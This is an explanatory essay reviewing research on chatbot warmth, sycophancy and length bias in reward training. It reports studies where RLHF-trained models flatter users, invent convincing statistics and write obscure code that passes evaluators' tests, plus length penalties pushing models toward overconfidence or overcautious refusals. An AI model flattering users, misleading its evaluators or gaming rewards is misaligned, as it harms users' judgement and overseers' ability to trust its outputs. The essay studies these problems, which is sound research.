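Agreeing with the driver is the only sycophantic part of the reply, and it is sycophantic only because the examiner was right that a stop sign requires a full stop. If the examiner had misread the sign, agreeing with the driver would have been accurate. Courtesy and empathy don't imply anything about the test, but encouragement does, so it would become flattery if the driver had also hit a parked car.

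Researchers define sycophancy differently. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) counts only replies that affirm a belief the user has stated, whether or not the belief is correct, which is easy to test with factual questions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also counts replies that affirm the user's actions or self-image. For example, a chatbot that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user's statement but still flatters the user.

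### Kind clinicians help patients a little

The best evidence that kindness does people good comes from medicine. *Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop and colleagues, 2018) pooled randomised trials on how clinicians talk to patients. Seven of the trials concerned empathy and, according to *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations*, compared patients whose clinicians had trained in empathy with patients whose clinicians had not. The patients' problems included chronic pain, anxiety, irritable bowel syndrome and distress from cancer.

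Howick and colleagues report the benefit as a standardised mean difference, which lets them combine trials that used different scales:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{average in one group} - \text{average in the other}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

The difference across pain, anxiety and satisfaction combined was 0.18 in favour of the trained clinicians. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient of a trained clinician would do better than a randomly chosen patient of an untrained one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if training had no effect. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.32, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

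These trials may understate the effect of empathy, since some clinicians probably ignored their training and some untrained ones were already kind. They may also overstate it, because nobody can hide a doctor's manner from the patient, and patients who like their doctor may report less pain.

Another 22 trials tested whether it helps to give patients positive expectations of their treatment. (The abstract gives a total of 28 trials, which the journal corrected to 29 in its *Errata* (2018).) The effect was larger on psychological outcomes, mostly pain (0.43), than on physical outcomes such as lung function and length of hospital stay (0.18). The 11 trials that looked for harm found none, but they were too imprecise to rule it out.

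The larger effect came from something more like encouragement than tone. "This should help" is a prediction, and a clinician can honestly make it only about treatments that tend to work. A chatbot that promised relief to everyone might ease some people's pain, but the promise would be dishonest.

A newer review by Leila Keshtkar and colleagues looked only at patients' satisfaction. According to HealthDay News (2024), it covered 14 trials with 1,986 patients and found that empathy seems to raise satisfaction, but the trials reported too little to estimate firmly how much. The reviewers had concerns about bias in all 14. Satisfaction is also a weaker test than pain, because a patient can be satisfied with bad advice.

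### Chatbots seem kinder than doctors

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public, and put them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals compared each physician's answer with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which.

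| | Physicians | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 52 | 211 |
| Quality of information (1–5) | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Rated empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |

The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer 78.6% of the time. But it was four times as long as the physician's, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators may have mistaken length for empathy. That preference fell to 71.4% when the physician's answer was longer than the median, and to 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter. Even this last comparison doesn't match the answers for length, because the longest quarter started at about 62 words, less than a third of the chatbot's average.

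One case suggests that the evaluators wanted more than information. Someone ran into a metal bar head first and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs and advised going to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The evaluators scored the physician's information slightly higher than the chatbot's (4.67 against 4.33), yet all three preferred the chatbot's answer, which they scored twice as high for empathy. That may have been a reasonable choice on behalf of a worried person, but empathy may not fully explain it, because the chatbot also gave more advice about what to do in the meantime.

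Ratings of quality and empathy correlated more strongly for physicians' answers (0.59) than for the chatbot's (0.32). Perhaps physicians who make the effort to be kind also tend to be thorough, whereas a chatbot can produce sympathy without effort. If so, warmth is better evidence of quality in a person's answer than in a chatbot's. The chatbot's correlation may also be weaker because its scores varied less.

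The evaluators were co-authors of the study, and they did not check accuracy separately. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports that on harder drug questions submitted by health professionals, ChatGPT's answers contained wrong facts three to eight times as often as physicians' did.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) repeated the comparison with 65 of the questions and 1,454 members of the public. Each person read one answer and rated it as if they had asked the question. The chatbot's answers again scored higher for empathy, 3.25 to 2.60.

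Trained students who didn't know that a chatbot was involved then coded what the answers contained. The chatbot's answers had more validation of feelings and more reassurance, but the largest difference was in how rushed the answers seemed. On a three-point scale, where higher meant more rushed, the physicians averaged 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. The chatbot also gave more medical information, but that doesn't seem to be what made its answers feel kind. Among the chatbot's answers, validation, reassurance and an unhurried, collaborative manner predicted higher empathy ratings, while the amount of medical content did not.

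Ruben and colleagues also varied who people believed had written the answers. The chatbot's answers averaged 3.65 for empathy when people thought a physician had written them and 3.30 when they thought a chatbot had. So readers value sympathy somewhat less when they believe no person wrote it, but most of the chatbot's advantage remained in this experiment.

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 such comparisons. A chatbot scored higher on empathy in 13 of them, and the other two both concerned dermatology. Pooling 13 studies gave a standardised mean difference of 0.87, nearly five times Howick and colleagues' figure for empathy.

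The two figures measure different things, though. Howick and colleagues' trials measured how patients felt after seeing a clinician, while Howcroft and colleagues' studies measured how kind a written answer seemed to an observer, never the person who had asked for help. All but one of Howcroft and colleagues' studies also used an unvalidated scale. It is therefore only a reasonable guess that a chatbot's kindness does patients some good.

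### Voters like warmth, and sometimes insults

Outside medicine, the largest source of evidence is people's votes on chatbots' answers. Arena used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort the answers on its site into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Arena instructed the model to ignore the user's messages and judge only the chatbot's style.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones, which were mildly dismissive or critical, 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers, which were angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive, beat neutral ones 54% of the time.

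This is probably because some people ask to be insulted. When a user types "Roast me", insults are a better answer than a polite refusal. Very negative answers seldom appear unless the request invites them, so these contests come from an unusual set of prompts, and the 54% doesn't show that people enjoy rudeness in general. The result fits the view that the right tone depends on the request.

The 64% figure needs similar care because, as Arena's analysts warn, positive answers may also be better answers. For example, a chatbot that can't help with a request will probably say so in a neutral tone, and it would lose the vote because it was unhelpful, not because of its tone. The analysts fitted a statistical model that estimated the effects of tone and emojis alongside those of length and formatting. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings,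 and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. But the adjustment can't account for accuracy or usefulness, which the analysts did not measure.

They also report that positive tone still had a strong effect when they left formatting out of the calculation. This is weaker support than it may seem, because if cheerful answers also tend to have more lists and headings, the measured effect of tone can include the effect of formatting.

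Even if voters like warmth for its own sake, their votes don't show whether the warmer answer was more likely to be wrong.

### Training for warmth made models less accurate

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by making five language models warmer and then counting their mistakes. The models ranged from a small version of Llama to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language, validation of the user and use of "we". They told it to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained the five models to imitate the rewrites.

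To measure warmth, they used a score based on how likely a small language model, GPT-2, thought the text was after different openings:

$$\text{warmth} = \log \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{“My friend said”})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{“The stranger said”})}$$

The score is positive if the text sounds more like a warm speaker (a friend, lover or mentor) than a cold one (a stranger, enemy or examiner). Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

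The original and retrained models then answered four sets of questions: general trivia, questions that invite popular misconceptions, questions about conspiracy theories, and medical exam questions reworded as if the user were asking about a relative. The retrained models made more mistakes on all four. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on the misconceptions, 5.4 on the conspiracy theories and 4.9 on the trivia. (In their abstract, the researchers give a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above all of these averages.)

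Ibrahim and colleagues also added statements of the user's feelings or mistaken beliefs to the questions, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
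| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

This training reduced accuracy most for sad users, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. This is the most troubling result, because sad users have the strongest claim to a kind answer.

Sycophancy explains only part of the increase in errors. The warm models' error rates were about seven percentage points higher even when users had expressed no opinion for them to agree with. When users stated a wrong belief, the increase was roughly four points larger.

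### What could explain the errors

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to the new style, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were 16% shorter, and shorter answers had slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

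In the most informative control, three of the models were retrained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so retraining alone didn't cause the warm models' extra errors. The control doesn't show which part of the warm style was responsible, because the cold style differed in more than warmth. For example, an instruction to be direct may help a model contradict a mistaken user.

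Simply instructing three of the original models to be warm also tended to raise errors, though the increase was smaller and less consistent. When users were mistaken, errors rose by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models learned the habits that accompany warmth in human writing. People who want to be kind often soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other. A model trained to sound more like a friend may therefore become more accommodating, even if none of its new training examples contains a falsehood. The examples may also have encouraged this directly, since GPT-4o's instructions included adding validation.

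The rewritten examples may not have been perfectly faithful either. The researchers compared 50 of them with the originals. If 2% of all the rewrites had blurred a fact, a sample of that size would have had about a 36% chance of containing none of the faulty ones. Such rare slips seem unlikely to have caused a seven-point rise in errors, though.

The experiment shows that one common way of making a model warmer can make it less accurate, but not that warm answers are worse than cool ones. Adding "Good luck with the revision!" to a correct answer leaves it correct, and a rater who prefers the friendlier of two equally accurate answers isn't making a mistake. Developers face a risk, though, because they can't reward the friendly sentence without also changing how the model chooses the rest of the answer.

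The researchers became more cautious between their preprint, titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), and the *Nature* version, whose title says "can reduce accuracy" instead. In the later version, they add that other methods of inducing warmth might not have the same effects. They also note that real users may seldom combine a sad disclosure, a false belief and a factual question in one message, in which case their tests would overstate the risk.

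### Agreement changes what people do next

Many people ask chatbots for relationship advice, where flattery is harder to detect than on factual questions, which have right answers. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

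The researchers then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported them or didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The table shows the effect of sycophantic replies compared with the others.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
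|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | up 62% | down 28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | up 43% | down 21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | up 25% | down 10% |

The first experiment is the most useful here because it varied tone and agreement separately. Each participant read a reply that was either sycophantic or didn't take their side, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Agreement had large effects on people's judgement, but tone had no significant effect, alone or in combination with agreement.

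This is good evidence that warmth and sycophancy can be separated, at least in their effects on the reader. A colder chatbot would not solve the problem, because a flat statement that the user did nothing wrong seems to mislead people about as much as a friendly one. In the experiment with labelled replies, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

A 2025 preprint of the research, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reports that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or to consider that person's point of view. This omission may partly explain why the replies harmed people's judgement, and it is hard for a reader to notice whatever the tone.

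The experiments measured what people intended to do just after reading the replies, but not whether they later apologised. The live chats also lacked an independent verdict on who had been at fault. Some of those participants may have been in the right, in which case a chatbot that persuaded them to apologise would have given bad advice. The imagined disputes avoid this problem if the forum's verdicts can be trusted.

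Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted them more and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, found that people split about evenly between more and less sycophantic answers. But their raters were judging answers to somebody else's invented question, while Cheng and colleagues' participants were, or imagined themselves to be, the person the chatbot was siding with. Flattery presumably works better on the person being flattered. If so, bystanders' ratings are a better guide than ordinary users' ratings to whether an answer was kind or merely agreeable. Developers who rely on users' approval have reason to worry about this, as OpenAI found when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

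### Teaching a model to disagree kindly

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two ways to make models warm without the errors. Training could reward warmth and accuracy together, so that sacrificing one for the other doesn't increase the reward. It could also use examples of people who are warm while disagreeing, such as skilled therapists. The researchers consider it an open question whether either method would preserve both qualities.

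The second idea addresses a likely gap in their training data. They drew their conversations from a general collection of requests for facts, advice, code and creative writing, and probably few of these had a user who was both upset and mistaken. A model trained on them would therefore have many examples of warm answers but few of warmly correcting a sad user.

A warm correction isn't especially hard to write. The learner driver could be told that a third fail is miserable, that the rest of her driving was good, and that the examiner was right because she has to stop completely even when the road is clear. This reply is courteous, empathetic and encouraging. A rater would be wrong to mark it down for being soft, or to prefer a reply that blamed the examiner.

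## Whether a useful cue stays useful once it is rewarded

Both sides could agree that, among the answers raters compared, longer ones were often better. They disagree more sharply about what happens when developers reward length, because training produces new answers, and among those, length may no longer be a sign of quality.

### Choosing a long answer and making one

Suppose a chatbot's answers to a question vary naturally in length and quality, that both follow a bell curve, and that the correlation between them is 0.5. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average, then:

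$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{length}] = 0.5 \times \text{length}$$

Someone who generates 16 answers and keeps the longest will get one about 1.77 standard deviations longer than average. Its expected quality is about 0.88 standard deviations above average, higher than roughly 81% of the chatbot's answers. Picking the best of the 16 would double that gain but would require reading them all.

Suppose developers reward length instead, and the policy learns to make every answer 1.77 standard deviations longer by restating its points. These answers are as long as the ones that best-of-16 picks, but they are no better than before. Length and quality were correlated because a third factor, perhaps how much the chatbot knew about the question, made some answers both longer and better, and restating points doesn't increase that factor.

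The gain need not be zero. It would be about 0.35 if each extra standard deviation of length brought enough new information to raise quality by 0.2, and negative if the repetition annoyed readers.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which people usually state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to Charles Goodhart's observation in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant later distinguished four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Applied to length, they are:

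- Regressional: the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the longest of 16 answers usually isn't the best.
- Causal: changing the measure doesn't change the goal, so padding an answer doesn't improve it.
- Extremal: the relationship breaks down at extreme values, so 300 words may be better than 100 while 3,000 are worse than either.
- Adversarial: someone games the measure, as a freelancer might pad a cover letter after learning that employers count words.

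The policy that restates its points is an example of causal Goodhart. Best-of-16 gains 0.88 when a perfect judge would gain 1.77, and this shortfall is an example of regressional Goodhart.

A correlation of 0.5 between length and quality is probably too high. At that correlation, the longest of eight answers would beat an ordinary one about 70% of the time, assuming the judge always picked the better answer. When Singhal and colleagues tested this, the longest of eight won 57% of comparisons on technical forum questions, which would fit a correlation of about 0.17. On their other two datasets, it won about half.

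However, the policy trained on length alone won 59% of comparisons on the forum questions. So rewarding length can still be useful if something else, such as the penalty for diverging from the starting model, discourages padding.

### A little pressure helps and a lot hurts

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens to quality as developers optimize harder for an imperfect reward. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then used those models to select high-scoring answers or to train a language model to produce them.

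True quality rose at first and then fell, even though the smaller models' scores kept rising. For best-of-N, the gain in true quality fitted this formula:

$$\text{gain} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selected answers are from what the starting model would usually write. The constant $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how fast the improvement runs out. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at $d = a/b$. Best-of-16 is fairly mild, with a $d$ of about 1.35. Best-of-60,000, the most extreme selection the researchers tried, reaches only about 3.2. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, but it also needed a larger $d$ to produce the same rise and fall in quality.

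An imperfect correlation is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus some unrelated noise, and that both follow bell curves. Then a constant fraction of any apparent gain is real:

$$\text{real gain} = \text{apparent gain} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If noise varies as much as quality does, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, however high the score goes, so stronger selection would keep helping. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart, and use length as their example. A reward model trained on answers where longer was always better will keep rewarding extra words after they stop helping. Gao and colleagues mention seeing this in other experiments, where trained policies wrote very long answers to requests that called for short ones.

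The bell curve assumption also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest scores. Suppose one in fifty of a chatbot's answers gets stuck repeating a paragraph until it hits the length limit. Someone who picks the longest answer would get one of these about 28% of the time when choosing from 16 answers, and about 98% of the time when choosing from 200.

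One remedy is to collect new ratings as the policy changes, so that the reward model can learn that long answers are no longer better. Gao and colleagues calculate that repeating this should reduce the losses from unfamiliar answers, but not those from noise. It works only if raters notice that the new answers are no better. Real raters can be fooled, unlike the large reward model in this experiment, whose scores were correct by definition.

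### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. The two models they used, with 7 billion parameters each, are small and now old.

One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model built from Arena votes and once with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. The other model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed two very simple tests. They had observed that people checked programs in much the same way.

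Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The wrong outputs in the table come from questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
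|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points and the share of mistaken verdicts by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs.

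The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, so consistency was a useful cue. One argument began by defending the first option and ended by defending the second. After training, the model argued consistently for wrong answers too, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The evaluator who approved one argument about academic publishing mentioned its made-up economic statistics as a reason.

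Something similar happened with the programs. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its error was easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator wrote, and its tangled structure made it hard to read.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. The evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the originals'. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being right, accuracy improved and evaluators mistook wrong outputs for correct ones far less often, so the damage came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning.

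The experiment did make checking difficult. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the readers had to rely partly on how good an argument looked. They might have done better with an hour. But Wen and colleagues point out that people who rate chatbots often spend only about a minute on a comparison. If these raters were asked for fresh ratings, they could reward the new, more convincing errors.

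### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a comparable problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

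The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

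OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new model did well on standard test sets, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. The trial measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. If the problem was that users approve of flattery, a trial that measures approval will favor the flattering model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

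It is hard to know how much of this was due to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI gave no measurements and called its explanation an early assessment. A thumbs-up may also never have been a good sign of quality on personal questions, in which case training revealed the problem but didn't cause it. Even so, the case is a reason not to assume that a signal that is good at finding bad answers is also good to train on.

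### Penalizing length made a model less accurate

Developers who think that length is spurious might simply subtract it from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters. For each answer, the policy received:

$$\text{reward} = \text{reward model's score} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

The model was trained four times with $\lambda$ set to each of 0, 4 and 8, each time from a different random seed. At $\lambda = 8$, an answer that is 34 tokens shorter gains about 2.7 points.

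The researchers then tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. They also gave the models a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and checked how often the models abandoned right answers when a user asked if they were sure.

| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
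| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on trivia | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But at the higher setting, the model also became more confident and much less accurate on trivia, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes.

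Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". Their explanation is that the policy could no longer raise its score by writing more, so training pushed it toward another feature that the reward model scores highly. Confidence was an obvious candidate because hedging takes extra words and, as Fein and colleagues found, reward models penalize hedging even in correct answers.

That explanation fits the rise in confidence, but perhaps not the whole result. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 with the higher penalty. Only 4 points of that 19-point increase came from higher confidence, while 15 came from lower accuracy. Sounding surer doesn't in itself make an answer wrong, so the penalty may have damaged the model's short factual answers in some other way. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether the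 reward for confidence was driving the change.

The experiment was also small, with one 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Answers were capped at 256 tokens during training. With four runs per setting, the 41% accuracy estimate has a confidence interval of 29% to 52%. The lower penalty produced changes in the same direction, but they were too small to distinguish from chance.

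Some other evidence suggests that length penalties can do harm. When Singhal and colleagues penalized length on their dialogues, average length fell from 94 tokens to 72, but the answers won only 44% of comparisons with those from ordinary training. On the web and forum questions, the policy's reward did not improve at all with the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues describe another team's experiments with a length penalty, in which the policy drifted towards overcautious refusals. Such refusals are nearly the opposite of overconfidence, so it may be hard to predict which new fault a penalty will produce.

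Sycophancy is another candidate. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers, according to other users, had behaved badly. Answers that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and posts. This makes sense, because "You did nothing wrong" needs less explanation than a tactful account of what the writer did wrong. (When the models gave only a verdict, there was no reliable difference in length.)

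A length penalty could therefore make a model more likely to agree with people. It didn't clearly do so in the training experiment. When challenged, the model trained with the penalty gave up right answers about as often as the original model, perhaps because the original already did so most of the time. The experiment tested factual challenges, not requests for moral support, so the penalty might still make a model more sycophantic about personal disputes.

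### Why a test on fixed answers can miss the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. They might find that it no longer favours length and still picks the better answer as often as before. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can always distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has shifted to another feature or been overcorrected. This is true even if the developer knows the exact quality of every answer in the set.

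To see why, suppose two developers use the same corrected reward model and the same test set, but one's chatbot repeats itself and the other's adds careful caveats. When training favors brevity, the first chatbot improves because it drops its repetition, while the second gets worse because it drops its caveats. The reward model's test scores are identical, because the test set doesn't include the answers that either chatbot will write after training. The proof likewise keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and varies only the starting policy.

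The theorem also implies that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by comparing the policy's answers with and without the correction, measuring their true quality and any other spurious features. This is difficult because it requires a measure of true quality and a list of the features that might have changed. The developer would miss a bias that moved to a feature not on the list.

The theorem shows that fixed tests can fail, but not how often. Fixed tests are still informative, though not decisive. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning.

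They also found a practical example of failure. A published correction for length bias almost eliminated the correlation between length and score across a pooled set of answers, cutting its average size from 0.316 to 0.037 over five reward models. But best-of-N compares answers to the same question, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With four of the five reward models, the correction now favoured shorter answers. When two of the corrected models each chose the best of 64 answers, a judge model preferred the uncorrected models' choices even after adjusting for length. (The correction by Fein and colleagues did better, improving the chosen answers for four of the five reward models.)

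Few developers of such corrections seem to check for substitution. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases of this kind, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it to another feature. Twelve reported that the trained policy or the selected answers had improved, but not what had happened to the other features.

### What each side can take from the length penalty

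People who defend the preference for length can say that it protected useful content. Some of the words in a long answer are caveats or reasons for disagreeing with the user, and a per-word penalty discourages these as much as padding. A developer who penalizes length may therefore remove things that are part of quality, even if length itself is not.

But the same experiment supports leaving length alone rather than rewarding it, at least on factual questions. Without the penalty, training made the answers slightly longer, from 192 tokens to 204, and trivia accuracy stayed at 56%.

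Critics can reply that the penalty failed because the developers still rewarded confidence, so the solution is to correct for that too. This may be right, and the experiment doesn't show that length was a good cue. But the failure does mean that identifying a spurious cue isn't enough to justify penalizing it. Correcting for both length and confidence could still push the policy towards flattery or needless refusals, and the developers would have to examine the new answers to find out.

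## How to tell which cues deserve reward

Developers have several tests for whether a cue deserves reward. Some show what sways raters, and others show what raises a reward model's score. Only the slowest and most expensive tests show whether users are better off. The cheapest test uses votes that people have already cast.

### Subtracting style from the votes

Arena ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model a single strength score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group behind Arena, adds the style of the two answers to the formula:

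$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ is a difference in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ is how much that difference sways voters. For length, with $\ell$ as the number of tokens in an answer and $N$ as a normalizing step:

$$z = N\left(\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}\right)$$

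Dividing by the two answers' combined length makes 20 extra tokens count for more when answers are short. The fraction is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. Normalizing puts length on the same scale as the formula's other features, the counts of headers, lists and bold passages.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a $\gamma$ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold. Between two equally strong models, being longer by one normalized unit raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the $\gamma$ for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore probably came from the length of the answers that contained them.

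The adjustment moved some models a long way in the rankings:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

But the adjustment can also take away credit a model has earned, which statisticians call over-control. Suppose a thorough chatbot beats a terse one 70% of the time, and its answers are always two normalized units longer. With $\gamma$ at 0.249, its adjusted win rate is 59%. The lower rate is fair if voters just liked the extra words, but if they chose the thorough chatbot for the useful points those words contained, it deserved the full 70%.

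LMSYS concedes that length may correlate with quality in ways the formula doesn't capture. Its example is a step-by-step explanation, which can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It hoped to run randomised trials to separate length from quality.

Leaderboards have since added more controls. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended Arena's formula to cover tone and emojis, and planned to apply it to every category of question. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. There, answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their competitors won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

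Scale AI's users also preferred answers that took longer to load. The company suspects that users took the wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, they had some reason to, because versions of Claude that reason at length before answering are slower and did better on hard questions. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, while adjusting for all three features put it third. The same votes can therefore produce quite different rankings, depending on which features analysts adjust for.

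Judge models may need this kind of adjustment more than people do. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 judge compare a GPT-4 model's ordinary answers with answers the same model gave when told to be more concise or more detailed. The model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The researchers fitted a formula with terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. This narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6%.

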